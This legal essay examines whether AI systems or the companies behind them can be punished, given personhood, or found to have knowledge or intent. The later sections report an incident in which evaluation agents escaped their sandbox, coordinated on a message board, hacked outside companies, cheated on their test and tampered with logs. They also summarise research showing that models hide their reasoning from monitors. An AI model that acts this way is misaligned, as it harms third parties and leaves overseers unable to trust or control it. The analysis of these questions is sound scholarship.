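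In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the law professors Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch consider cases where an AI system does something that would be a crime if a person did it, but prosecutors can't identify a guilty person behind the system. They argue that punishing the system would be less incoherent than it sounds, because courts already punish companies, convict people of some offences without proof of a guilty mind, and attribute one party's state of mind to another. Punishment might also make developers and owners more careful, since they wouldn't want to lose a valuable system, and it could publicly condemn the harm to victims. But they conclude that it isn't justified, because it could be costly and would require radical legal change. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, perhaps with wider civil liability.

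A common objection to punishing AI systems is that punishment requires either an offender who can understand it or assets to take. A burglar can understand that his sentence condemns what he did. Deleting a model may satisfy the victim, but it conveys nothing to a model that can't understand the reason. The threat of deletion may not deter the system either, unless avoiding deletion matters to its goals. If a court deletes one copy and the owner starts another, it is unclear whether the court has punished the offender. Companies may not understand punishment any better than software does, but they have money and managers who worry about losing it. Since an AI system has no money of its own, it would be simpler to fine its owner directly.

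The law could give AI systems assets to lose. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) describes a proposal by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein to let advanced AI systems own property and make contracts, so that the law can hold them to account. A system with goals needs money or computing power to pursue them, so a court could influence it by threatening to cut these off, even if it couldn't feel fear. Whether this would work is an empirical question that, according to the article, needs much more study. The proposal would also require the law to treat the system as a legal person.

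### AI legal personhood

A legal person can own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. An entity can have this status even if it doesn't matter for its own sake. A university, for example, is a legal person because it needs to employ staff and own buildings. List would therefore give AI systems legal personhood only if this served the interests of beings that matter in themselves, above all humans. He thinks a system would have to be at least potentially conscious to have rights for its own sake, but could be responsible for what it does without being conscious.

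In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons", responsible for repairing any damage they cause. A group of experts called this ethically and legally inappropriate in an open letter. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* reports that nothing further has come of the suggestion. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, published this discussion paper in July 2025 to encourage debate rather than propose reforms.

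Under present law, nobody can sue or prosecute an AI system, and the Law Commission calls legal personality for AI a "perhaps radical" option. Legal personality could fill gaps in liability, encourage innovation by separating developers from their systems' liabilities, and perhaps give the systems a reason to avoid harm. But developers might use the systems as "liability shields", and giving software funds that claimants could reach would be complicated. Legislators would also have to choose which systems qualify, how to identify them, and what sanctions to impose for crimes. The Commission doubts that any current system is advanced enough for legal personality. It adds that granting it would leave other questions open, such as whether to hold an AI system to a human professional's standard of care.

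English law has not moved towards giving AI legal personality since then. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group on English law and technology, addresses the issue in a statement on liability for AI harms. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the statement assumes that AI has no legal personality and cannot itself be legally responsible, and considers when people and businesses can be liable instead.

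Several American states have ruled out AI personhood by statute, including Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. According to AI Law Wiki (2026), Tennessee's legislature passed a bill in April 2026 that excludes AI from the legal definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person", by 26 votes to 6 in the Senate and 93 to 2 in the House. By September it had become law, and AI Frontiers counted 12 states where legislators had introduced such bills since 2022. Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 to 2 in March, but by June the state had enacted few AI laws of any kind, and the sponsor was considering new versions of his ideas, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026).

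Legislators have different reasons for these bills. Idaho's was mainly a response to campaigns for the rights of animals and nature, while the sponsor of Ohio's appeals to the belief that God made only humans in his image. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that Oklahoma's sponsor wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". In September, Kentucky representative Adrielle Camuel announced a bill to confirm that AI is not a person and that nobody can use it to avoid criminal liability (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

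The statutes have little immediate effect, because no AI system had legal rights or duties anyway. They mainly stop judges from recognising AI personhood in future. The Regulatory Review's article objects that the statutes are permanent, and suggests that a ban could expire after ten years unless legislators renewed it. Such a ban would still prevent companies from shifting liability onto their software while it was in force.

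Delaware, where more than a million businesses are registered, is considering a way to give AI agents some of the powers of a legal person without making them legal persons. In July 2026 its Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, and John Nay, the head of the company Norm Ai, proposed an "artificial intelligence company" in a Fortune commentary. An AI agent would run the company's daily affairs under regulators' supervision. The company could own property, take on obligations and be sued in its own name, according to The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity*. The proposal's backers say this would create "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach".

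Critics suspect that Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies would protect the people behind those companies. Jenkins (2026), writing for corporate lawyers, describes the proposal as intended to help shield owners from liability for what their agents do, and asks why anyone would want that. He reports that the law professor Ann Lipton doubts it would give owners the protection they expect. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, regard companies run only by machines as a step towards humans losing control. They want a natural person to control every AI system, and records of its decisions that humans can read in court. James Comer, who chairs the US House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan on 26 October (TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026)). The plan was still only a proposal in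 late November, and Jenkins expects a bill in 2027.

If the pricing agent ran such a company, customers who had overpaid for parasols could sue the company without proving that a human had agreed to anything, provided the court attributed the agent's messages to the company. But if the owner had withdrawn the profits each month, the customers might win and collect nothing. The amount they could collect would depend on how much money or insurance Delaware required the company to keep.

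### Deciding without being responsible

One can consistently accept that an AI system decides and deny that it is responsible. On List's account, a system decides if it acts on its own representations and goals, but it is responsible only if it can also judge its choices morally and act on those judgements. Someone could say that the agent at PocketOS decided to delete the database and still hold only people responsible for the loss. This partly answers supporters of the tool view who worry about talk of machine decisions, because such talk need not shift any blame to the machine. List says that even legal personhood for AI would not absolve the people who build, authorise or operate it, just as a company's personhood does not absolve its directors.

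Someone who accepts that software can make decisions needs a better reason than "it is only software" to deny that it is responsible for them. A better reason is that the system cannot reliably act on moral considerations. That may be true of one system and false of a later one, and a statute that denies legal personhood to both would not change which of them deserved blame.

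## Whether knowledge spread across people and machines can be added up

A court may not need to settle whether software can decide for itself if it can establish what a company knew by combining what its employees knew with the information stored on its machines. In the online lender's case, a data scientist knew what was in the training data, a credit manager knew the cut-off, and the lender's servers held a record of every refusal. None of the staff knew that the model refused more applicants from one ethnic group. American courts have disagreed for decades over whether a company can know something that nobody in it knows. Courts that accept this idea usually rely on the collective knowledge doctrine, under which a company knows the sum of what its employees know.

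### The Bank of New England's missing reports

In the 1980s American banks had to report any cash transaction over $10,000 to the government within fifteen days. On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, James McDonough, a regular customer at one branch of the Bank of New England, withdrew more than that in cash by handing a teller two to four cheques at once, each for less than $10,000. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, after it had received a grand jury subpoena. A jury convicted it of 31 felonies, each of which required proof that it had "willfully" failed to report. Prosecutors also charged McDonough and two head tellers, but failed to convict any of them.

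At the trial that led to *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was "the totality of what all of the employees know" in their work. If one employee knew one facet of the reporting requirement and others knew the rest, the bank knew them all. The bank objected that this allowed the jury to convict the bank merely for negligently maintaining a poor communications network. On appeal, Judge Bownes rejected the objection, reasoning that large companies divide their operations into small parts and that what they know about an operation is the aggregate of those parts. He therefore found the instruction "not only proper but necessary".

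The instruction let jurors add up what employees knew about the law, but they did not need to add up the cash, because a single teller handled each withdrawal and saw the whole amount. In *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, Diamantis (2019) instead writes that separate tellers each paid out part of the money, and concludes that the court attributed to the bank an inference no employee had made. The facts in the judgment do not support this account, so the case is weaker authority for combining figures than its reputation suggests.

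Prosecutors also had to prove that the bank had acted willfully. Jurors could find this if a single employee had acted willfully, or if the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. They heard evidence of both. A former teller testified that Patricia Murphy, a head teller, knew McDonough's withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file a report because he was "a good customer". Other staff speculated that he was a bookmaker. An internal memo concluded that anyone managing the branch must have known something strange was going on.

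Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026), in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*, argue that the appeal court seems to have relied on Murphy's wilfulness. If so, the case was an ordinary application of *respondeat superior*, even though the court discussed collective knowledge. This reading is plausible but not certain, because the jury found Murphy not guilty of aiding the bank's failures, and the testimony about a deliberate choice concerned only one occasion. The jury convicted the bank 31 times, so it may have relied on the bank's indifference instead.

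### Scraps of innocent knowledge

The D.C. Circuit (2010), a federal appeals court in Washington, took a narrower view in a civil case. Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) was advising the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on recycling radioactively contaminated materials. It had certified that it had no conflicts of interest, but it had business relationships with companies involved in such recycling. The government sued under the False Claims Act, which penalises anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for government money. SAIC faced about $6.5 million in tripled damages and penalties.

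The trial judge had told jurors to treat everything SAIC's employees knew as "one collective pool of information". The D.C. Circuit held that this was a mistake and set aside the verdict under the Act. It adopted another court's warning that a claimant could use the doctrine to piece together "scraps of 'innocent' knowledge" from people who had never been in contact. Under that instruction, jurors could have found that SAIC knew about its conflicts even if no employee knew of both the contract and the other relationships, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. In the court's view, that would have amounted to liability for negligence. The court sent the fraud claims back to the trial court, because a jury relying only on what individual employees knew could still have found that the company had knowingly submitted false claims. It left in place the verdict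 that SAIC had broken its contract.

The judges also explained why the reasoning in the bank's case did not apply. Bownes had worried that companies could escape liability by dividing up what they know, but Congress had already dealt with that problem in the False Claims Act by defining "knowingly" to include deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. If a contractor's structure kept it from learning that its claims were false, the government could try to prove recklessness, and the court accepted that evidence about SAIC's "systems and structure" could help. Both courts would therefore let a jury find against a company for the way it was organised, as Bant would under her theory of systems intentionality, but the D.C. Circuit required something worse than carelessness.

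### Collective knowledge and collective intent

Nyquist and colleagues use an example to separate collective knowledge from the more ambitious idea of collective intent. One employee certifies to a government agency that the company has no conflict of interest. Another knows of a conflict but has never heard of the certificate. Under the collective knowledge doctrine, the company knows that it made the statement and knows the facts that make it false. Under a theory of collective intent, the company has also lied, because it had all the relevant facts and made the statement anyway. But neither employee lied, and it is hard to see how combining two honest people's information could produce a dishonest purpose. American courts have generally rejected collective intent for this reason, even when they accept that knowledge can be combined.

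A prosecution of Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a Californian utility, seemed for a time to be an exception. Prosecutors accused it of knowingly and willfully violating pipeline safety law, and told the grand jury, which decides whether to bring charges, that it could look at the actions of all the company's employees instead of finding one guilty person. In 2015 the judge refused to dismiss the charges. He stressed that prosecutors were not asking the grand jury to "aggregate innocent pieces of information", because their theory was that employees had known of a safety duty and disregarded it. Some commentators nevertheless concluded that he had endorsed collective intent. At trial in 2016, he told jurors that they could find PG&E had acted willfully only if a particular employee had.

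The Justice Department has since moved further away from these theories. In June 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of its Criminal Division, said enforcement of the main foreign bribery statute should focus on individual misconduct and not on "collective knowledge theories". In December he and Todd Blanche, the Deputy Attorney General, said prosecutors should generally seek a criminal resolution against a company only if they could also charge an individual whose conduct they could fairly attribute to it. Galeotti allowed for exceptions. Nyquist and colleagues at the law firm Covington & Burling doubt this changes much in practice, because courts were already sceptical. They also warn companies that a later administration could reverse the policy before the time limit for bringing charges runs out.

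The policy matters more for companies that automate. A prosecutor who needs a guilty employee can usually look for one among the people who handled a transaction. If software handled it, there may be no employee to charge, even if the company's records are complete.

### Three withdrawals and a $10,000 limit

Suppose a customer withdraws $4,000, $3,500 and $3,000 from a bank on the same day, a total of $10,500. A law makes it a crime for a bank to knowingly fail to report same-day withdrawals by one customer that total more than $10,000. The bank's compliance officer knows the rule but has never heard of the customer, and nobody files a report. This could happen in at least three ways:

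- **Three clerks:** clerks at different branches each pay out one of the sums, and none of them knows about the other two.
- **Unopened database:** the bank's software also adds up each customer's withdrawals overnight and stores the total of $10,500 in a database that nobody opens.
- **AI agent:** the bank has put an AI agent in charge of preparing reports. The agent calculates the total, compares it with the limit and files nothing.

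| | Three clerks | Unopened database | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Respondeat superior* | The bank does not know the total | The bank does not know the total | The bank knows the total only if the agent counts as an employee |
| Collective knowledge | The bank knows the rule and each withdrawal, but not clearly the total | The database adds nothing, because it is not an employee | The bank knows the total if the agent counts as an employee |
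| Reasoning in SAIC | The bank is liable only if it was reckless or deliberately ignorant | Recklessness is easier to prove if the bank knew the totals were there | Recklessness depends on how the bank tested and supervised the agent |

The result for the clerks is uncertain because pooling facts is different from drawing a conclusion from them. Diamantis asks the reader to imagine being handed $1.61, $2.37 and $0.96 and asked whether this makes five dollars. Most people have the information but don't know the answer until they add the amounts, which come to $4.94. Similarly, a court that pools what the clerks and the compliance officer know has three figures and a rule, but somebody still has to notice that the customer was the same person each time, add the figures and compare the total with the limit.

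If a court went further and credited the bank with knowing everything that follows from the pooled facts, companies would know every consequence of every fact known to any of their staff. No human being knows every consequence of what they know. A mathematician, for example, can know the axioms of arithmetic without knowing all its theorems.

In the database case, the bank has added up the withdrawals, so it seems closer to knowing the total, but the traditional doctrine pools only what employees know. If the customer had used cash machines instead of clerks, no employee would have known of even one withdrawal, so there would be nothing to pool. Judges developed the doctrine to stop companies from hiding behind their size, but it becomes less effective as companies automate. Courts could fill the gap by adopting Diamantis's later theory of the extended corporate mind and treating the database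 as part of the bank's memory.

Pooling knowledge may be unnecessary with the AI agent. If a court treats the agent as an employee, one "employee" had both the total and the limit, and ordinary *respondeat superior* would make that knowledge the bank's. That knowledge would not show that the bank willfully broke the law. The agent might have failed to file because of a software fault, or because a manager had instructed it not to bother good customers, and only the manager's instruction looks like willfulness.

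Under the policy that Blanche and Galeotti described, prosecutors would usually leave the bank alone unless they found someone like that manager.

### Effort and obviousness

Diamantis thinks both existing doctrines give companies bad incentives. Under *respondeat superior*, a company has reason to keep information scattered, because it is safer if no employee knows enough to be guilty. The collective knowledge doctrine encourages it to collect and process everything, however little crime this prevents. Compliance is already expensive, and he cites a report that JPMorgan has three times as many compliance officers as the FBI has agents.

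Under his "functional" account, a company knows whatever any employee knows in the course of work, and also whatever follows from this by a short enough step. The length of the step depends on effort and obviousness. Effort is what it would cost the company to design, install and run a system that would put an employee in a position to draw the conclusion. Obviousness is the proportion of comparable companies, judged by things like size and industry, that already have such a system. Low effort and high obviousness each make the company more likely to count as knowing. Expert witnesses could give evidence on both.

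Suppose the three clerks' bank keeps all its accounts on one computer system, and nearly every bank of its size adds up same-day withdrawals automatically. The bank would then know that the customer had withdrawn $10,500, even if it had never set up the calculation. The case for saying the bank knows is stronger in the database version, because the bank has already calculated the total and only has to look at it. A bank with paper ledgers at three branches might not know, since its staff would have to compare the ledgers by hand every evening. Diamantis expects automation and AI to make compliance cheaper, which on his account means companies will know more.

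This test relies on what other companies do, which is a weakness. If no lender checks whether its model treats ethnic groups differently, then the difference is not obvious, and the whole industry can stay ignorant. Diamantis replies that governments can change industry practice through guidance, enforcement and civil liability, but that helps only if a regulator acts before the harm is done. The account also starts from what employees know, so it does not easily cover the cash machines unless a court combines it with his theory of the extended mind. He concedes that his test would cost more to apply than the present rules, and that companies would find it harder to predict the result.

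### A score for what a company can find out

Elija Perrier, in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, tries to measure the same thing with a formula that does not depend on employees. Perrier's idea is that what a company knows depends on how quickly and reliably it can find something out. A company might have several procedures for establishing a fact, such as searching a database or asking a language model to summarise its emails. Each procedure gets a score between 0 and 1:

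*S* = (1 − *e*) / (1 + *T*/*τ*)

Here *T* is the time or cost the procedure is expected to take, *τ* is a reference time suited to the context, and *e* is the chance of error. The error can arise when the system searches for information, when a language model writes an answer, or when the company checks the result. If the errors at these stages are independent, the overall chance is:

*e* = 1 − (1 − *e*<sub>search</sub>)(1 − *e*<sub>writing</sub>)(1 − *e*<sub>checking</sub>)

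The company's score for a fact is the best score among the procedures available to it. The company counts as knowing the fact if that score reaches a threshold, which depends on the stakes and the legal standard.

Suppose the bank can find the $10,500 with a database query that takes six minutes. No language model is involved, and the search has an error rate of 2% and the checking step 3%, so the overall chance of error is about 5%. If the reference time is one hour, the score is 0.95 divided by 1.1, or about 0.86. If a clerk has to compare records by hand for three hours with the same accuracy, the score is 0.95 divided by 4, or about 0.24. With a threshold of 0.8, the bank knows the total in the first case but not in the second.

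Perrier connects the score to familiar legal categories. A company has actual knowledge if it ran a procedure whose tested reliability was high enough. It has constructive knowledge, meaning that the law treats it as knowing what it ought to have known, if a good enough procedure was available but nobody used it. The three clerks' bank would have constructive knowledge if it could have run the six-minute query. In the database case, the bank would have actual knowledge because its software ran the calculation, even though nobody looked at the result. The bank would also have actual knowledge in the AI agent case if it had tested the agent properly. If it had not tested the agent at all, Perrier would count that as evidence of recklessness.

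The formula is less precise than it looks, because its result depends heavily on the reference time. If a court used the fifteen days that the old reporting rule gave banks, instead of one hour, the score for three hours of comparing records by hand would rise from 0.24 to 0.94, and the bank would count as knowing the total after all. The mathematics can't settle which reference time is right, so a court would have to decide how quickly the bank should have been able to find the answer. That is much the same judgement it would have made without a formula.

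The formula also allows speed to make up for inaccuracy. An instant procedure that is wrong one time in five scores 0.8, the same as a perfectly accurate one that takes a quarter of the reference time. A judge might reasonably say that only the accurate procedure gives the bank knowledge. Perrier has so far tested the framework only in a toy simulation, with two imaginary companies searching 62 invented documents, so we don't yet know whether courts could agree on the numbers for a real company. The more practical part of the proposal may be the records it would require. If a company had to log its queries and measure its error rates, a court could at least see what the company had looked for and how reliable the answers were.

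### The programmer's knowledge

Singapore's highest court took a different approach in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), which concerned trades between computer programs. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. B2C2 traded on it using software written largely by one of its directors, Maxime Boonen. He had programmed it to quote an extreme price of 10 bitcoin for one ether if it lacked enough market data to calculate a normal price. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut off the data. The exchange's software then bought ether from B2C2 on behalf of other customers at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine discovered this the next day and cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued.

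Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because the buyers had been mistaken about the price and B2C2 had known it, or ought to have. But no one at B2C2 had known about the trades when they happened. The majority held that where a program is deterministic, meaning it always produces the same output from the same input, the court should look at what its programmer knew. They asked whether Boonen, when he wrote the program or at any time up to the trades, had realised that only someone making a mistake would accept the extreme price, and had meant to take advantage of that. They found that he had not and upheld the contracts.

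Lord Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge sitting in Singapore, dissented. He thought it artificial to decide the case by what a programmer had in mind before anything went wrong. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of these trades. He concluded that such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, and he would have allowed Quoine to undo the trades.

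The advantage of the majority's approach is that it relies on a real person's state of mind, so a court cannot build knowledge out of stored data and treat a company as knowing everything on its servers. But that person's knowledge would rarely count against the bank. The programmer who wrote the overnight calculation knew that it would produce totals, not that this customer would withdraw $10,500. Her knowledge would count heavily against the bank if she had designed the software to drop totals just over the limit, but few programmers do that. The approach is even harder to apply to an AI agent that has learned its behaviour from data, because the people who trained it may have had no view about what it would do with a large withdrawal. The majority confined their reasoning to deterministic programs and left open how to treat systems that learn.

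Lord Mance's test would work for a learning system too. Anyone at the bank who saw the agent's calculation would realise that the bank had to file a report. But his test suited a dispute over whether one party could keep an accidental windfall, where a court can reverse the trade without accusing anybody of wrongdoing. It is much more serious to convict a bank of knowingly breaking the law because a reasonable person would have understood figures that nobody at the bank had read.

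### Whether this punishes negligence

The Bank of New England's lawyers said that adding up knowledge would punish a company for poor communication, and the D.C. Circuit agreed in SAIC's case. Legislators usually punish knowing offences more severely than careless ones, so a court that stretches the meaning of knowledge in this way gives careless companies a punishment meant for companies that knowingly broke the law.

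Diamantis accepts the objection to the collective knowledge doctrine but denies that it applies to his own test. A negligence test would hold a company to what an average company would have worked out with reasonable effort, while his requires that a large majority of similar companies would have drawn the conclusion with very little effort. He adds that criminal law already treats some people as knowing things they have not confirmed. For example, a courier who suspects that a suitcase contains drugs and deliberately avoids looking inside is no less culpable than one who looks.

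This makes his test demanding, but carelessness is still not quite the same as knowledge. The courier suspects the truth and takes steps to avoid it, whereas a bank that has simply failed to install software its competitors use may have suspected nothing. That bank can fairly be called grossly negligent, and a legislature could make gross negligence an offence, but the bank did not know about the $10,500. Perrier's constructive knowledge has the same limitation. It suits laws that cover what a company "knew or ought to have known", but not laws that require actual knowledge.

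The objection is therefore strongest in the case of the three clerks, because no person or system at the bank had combined the figures. At most, one can say that somebody should have. In the database case, a court would need to know why nobody opened the database. If the bank created the totals to find reportable withdrawals and told an employee to read them each morning, it resembles a person who leaves a letter from the tax office unopened. If the total was one of millions of figures that accounting software produced for some other purpose, it is much harder to say the bank knew it.

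Attribution is easiest to defend in the case of the AI agent. The bank gave the agent the job of finding withdrawals over the limit, and the agent found one. If a clerk with the same job had added up the figures and kept quiet, then under *respondeat superior* the bank would have known the total, however carefully it had trained and supervised him. Someone who thinks this is unfair to a careful bank objects to *respondeat superior* itself, not only to its use for machines. But a clerk who keeps quiet has usually done something wrong, while an agent may have failed to file a report because its connection failed. The court could reasonably hold that the bank knew the total and still require separate proof that its failure to report was willful.

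The online lender is closer to the bank with the three clerks. Its servers may hold all the data needed to show that the model refuses more applicants from one ethnic group, but somebody would have to compare thousands of refusals and allow for differences in income and credit history. Perrier discusses a similar case, in which a company never runs a cheap and reliable test for gender bias on its recruitment software, and argues that the company has constructive knowledge of the bias. Failing to run such a test would be a good reason to hold the lender liable under a law that requires reasonable care, but a weak reason to convict it of knowingly rejecting people because of their ethnicity. The case for conviction would be much stronger if a data scientist had suggested the test and a director had told her to drop the idea, because somebody would then have suspected the answer and chosen not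 to find out.

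## Whether the system's own knowledge or intent has to be shown

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI was the developer, the deployer and the user of the agents, so nobody had to work out which of the three should answer for the break-in. But hacking is usually a crime only when it is intentional, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended to hack Hugging Face. A court could try to find intent in the agents' own behaviour. Legislators could also stop requiring intent, or could punish companies for failing to take precautions.

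### The Hugging Face incident

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. Each had to break into a piece of practice software and bring back a hidden answer. To see what the models were capable of, OpenAI ran the test with weaker safeguards than it uses for its public models. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions, began exchanging messages, and looked for the answers on other companies' systems.

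Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, described the scale of the incident to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also got into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and into part of OpenAI's own research network.

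The break-in did not improve the agents' scores. Most of the agents had already obtained the right answers by cheating, but they had read online that the test would also check how they had found those answers. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this.

In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and getting forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about the same kind of activity, and the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). But the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know about the board or understand how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI resumed the tests after rebuilding the affected server in July, and the agents reached Hugging Face within days.

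### Why the hacking statute fits badly

At this hearing, Paul Ohm objected that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires a person to "intentionally access" a computer. Johnson (2026) quotes his illustration of the problem in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*. If someone replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" throughout the long reports on the incident, they would read like an indictment containing a confession, but without that change there is no employee to indict.

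Justice Department policy widens the gap by requiring prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the current statute for these hacks.

Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, point to a provision that covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage" as a result. They argue that it could be reckless to disable the safeguards on a highly capable model, tell it to exploit software and leave it with an outside connection. But the provision applies recklessness to the damage, and the access must still be intentional.

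The two cases cited do not remove this obstacle. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers and did more damage than he had planned. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a court allowed a claim to proceed that a carmaker's remote software update had damaged a car's system. Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, and Porsche sent its update to its customers' cars on purpose, whereas OpenAI wanted its agents to attack practice software. *Morris* would be a closer precedent if Morris had been studying his program in a laboratory and it had escaped.

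A prosecutor might instead argue that OpenAI knew what would happen. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI governance, told Johnson that only the first company to have such an incident could say it had not known its agents could do this. Days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that its models had got into the systems of three organisations during tests. Alston & Bird (2026) add that courts can treat wilful blindness as knowledge, as when a courier avoids looking inside the suitcase.

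Kajunju's argument is weaker for the first incident but will become stronger with each later one, much as Bant's does when a company keeps running a faulty system. Knowing that agents sometimes escape is also different from knowing that these agents would break into another company. In Tech Policy Lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026), Ryan Calo doubts that a criminal case would succeed. He thinks a company would have to be "substantially certain the crime would occur" and go ahead anyway. The staff who let the evaluation continue in June had reason to worry about the message board, but that falls far short of being certain that the agents would break into another company.

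### Inferring intent from behaviour and records

In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose that courts examine three observable features of an AI system for evidence about the people behind it. The system's goal-directedness would serve as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict the results of its actions as a proxy for foresight, and its safety architecture as a proxy for the care that somebody took. Mukherjee and Chang call this a legal fiction and do not want the system to become a legal person or a defendant.

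The court would then draw a graph showing how people, organisations and AI systems influenced one another, and use it to divide the fault. Mukherjee and Chang imagine a user who asks an AI system for a report on market trends. The system creates several other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Her instruction was general and lawful, so it is hard to show that she intended any copying, and the developer can say that it sells a tool with many proper uses. The court would use the graph to examine earlier choices, asking, for example, who gave the system access to the material and who could have restricted its copying.

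In the Hugging Face case, the first two features would be easy to find. The agents pursued their answers for days despite many obstacles. In its recorded reasoning, one agent described the attack as "potentially outside intended scope" and "arguably unauthorized", then returned to the goal of finding the solution. The evidence on safety architecture would be mixed, since OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents but had also weakened their safeguards.

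From there the graph would lead back to the people who chose the safeguards, those who left the evaluation running in June, and those who trained the main model. OpenAI found that training had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating, which may have made the model more inclined to cheat in the test. Tracing the graph back is useful because it would replace a vague complaint about a rogue system with questions to particular staff about particular dates.

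But it would not supply the missing intent. The agents were trying to pass the test, while OpenAI was trying to find out whether they could pass it properly. Even if a court accepted that the agents meet List's conditions for agency, it would have found an aim that the company did not share. The conduct that the graph traces back to OpenAI's staff looks like carelessness, or at worst recklessness.

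To convict OpenAI of intentional access, a court would have to treat the agents as employees and attribute their intent to the company. Ohm's substitution is a quick version of that comparison. The *respondeat superior* condition that employees act for their employer's benefit is now weak, but it could be another obstacle because the agents were spoiling OpenAI's test and attacking its own network.

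The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* raises a further problem with asking whether a human who did the same things would have broken the law. AI agents can do things that would be very hard for a human, so judges and jurors may have trouble imagining a human doing them. At Hugging Face, they would have to imagine about 700 participants. One agent wrote in its reasoning that "we should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm", and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. A court that combined the first agent's knowledge with the second agent's push to go ahead would be constructing the kind of collective intent that American courts have generally rejected for employees.

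### Whether a model's stated reasoning is reliable

All of this depends heavily on text that the models wrote. Many current models produce a chain of thought, which is written working that comes before an answer or action. Phrases such as "arguably unauthorized" look like a record of knowing wrongdoing, and a prosecutor would want to read them to a jury. But the text may leave out what caused the model's behaviour.

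Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning shows what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a hint had led a model to change its answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. They also trained models on tasks with a built-in way to cheat. The models learned to cheat on more than 99% of prompts, but in most of the tasks their reasoning mentioned the trick less than 2% of the time.

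Training can make a model's written reasoning even less informative. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model often went on cheating but stopped writing about it. If courts convicted companies based on incriminating reasoning, companies would have a motive to train their agents not to write it, which would not make the agents safer.

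Other findings help the prosecutor more. In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that models had difficulty hiding their aims when a task was too hard to do without writing the steps down. An attack that takes days is closer to that kind of task than to a multiple-choice question. This advantage will shrink as models do more without written reasoning, or write it in a form that people cannot follow. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing group Apollo Research, told the Senate hearing that researchers had already seen an OpenAI model in 2025 produce reasoning that was partly not in English and not fully understandable.

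A court could reasonably give an agent's written reasoning more weight when it suggests knowledge than when it doesn't. If an agent wrote that its access was unauthorised and then continued, that is fairly good evidence that the information was available to it. Reasoning that contains nothing suspicious is weak evidence of innocence, because models often leave out what influenced them. In either case, the court should compare the text with what the agent did. Painter told senators that the agents had spent days trying to conceal their cheating, including by interfering with logs. That conduct supports an inference of concealment even if the court disregards the agents' reasoning, though it also means that some of the logs may be unreliable.

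### Objective standards for agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that present AI programs do not have intentions as humans do, so a law that depends on intent may excuse harm simply because somebody used AI to cause it. They compare such programs to agents that act for people and create risks for others. They conclude that the law should judge what the programs do by objective standards, such as reasonable care or strict liability, and apply those standards to the people and companies that design, deploy and use the programs.

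Tort law already judges careless drivers this way. Ayres and Balkin also mention a less direct method, in which the law presumes that someone intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of an action. This would keep the word "intent" in the statute but make intent much easier to prove.

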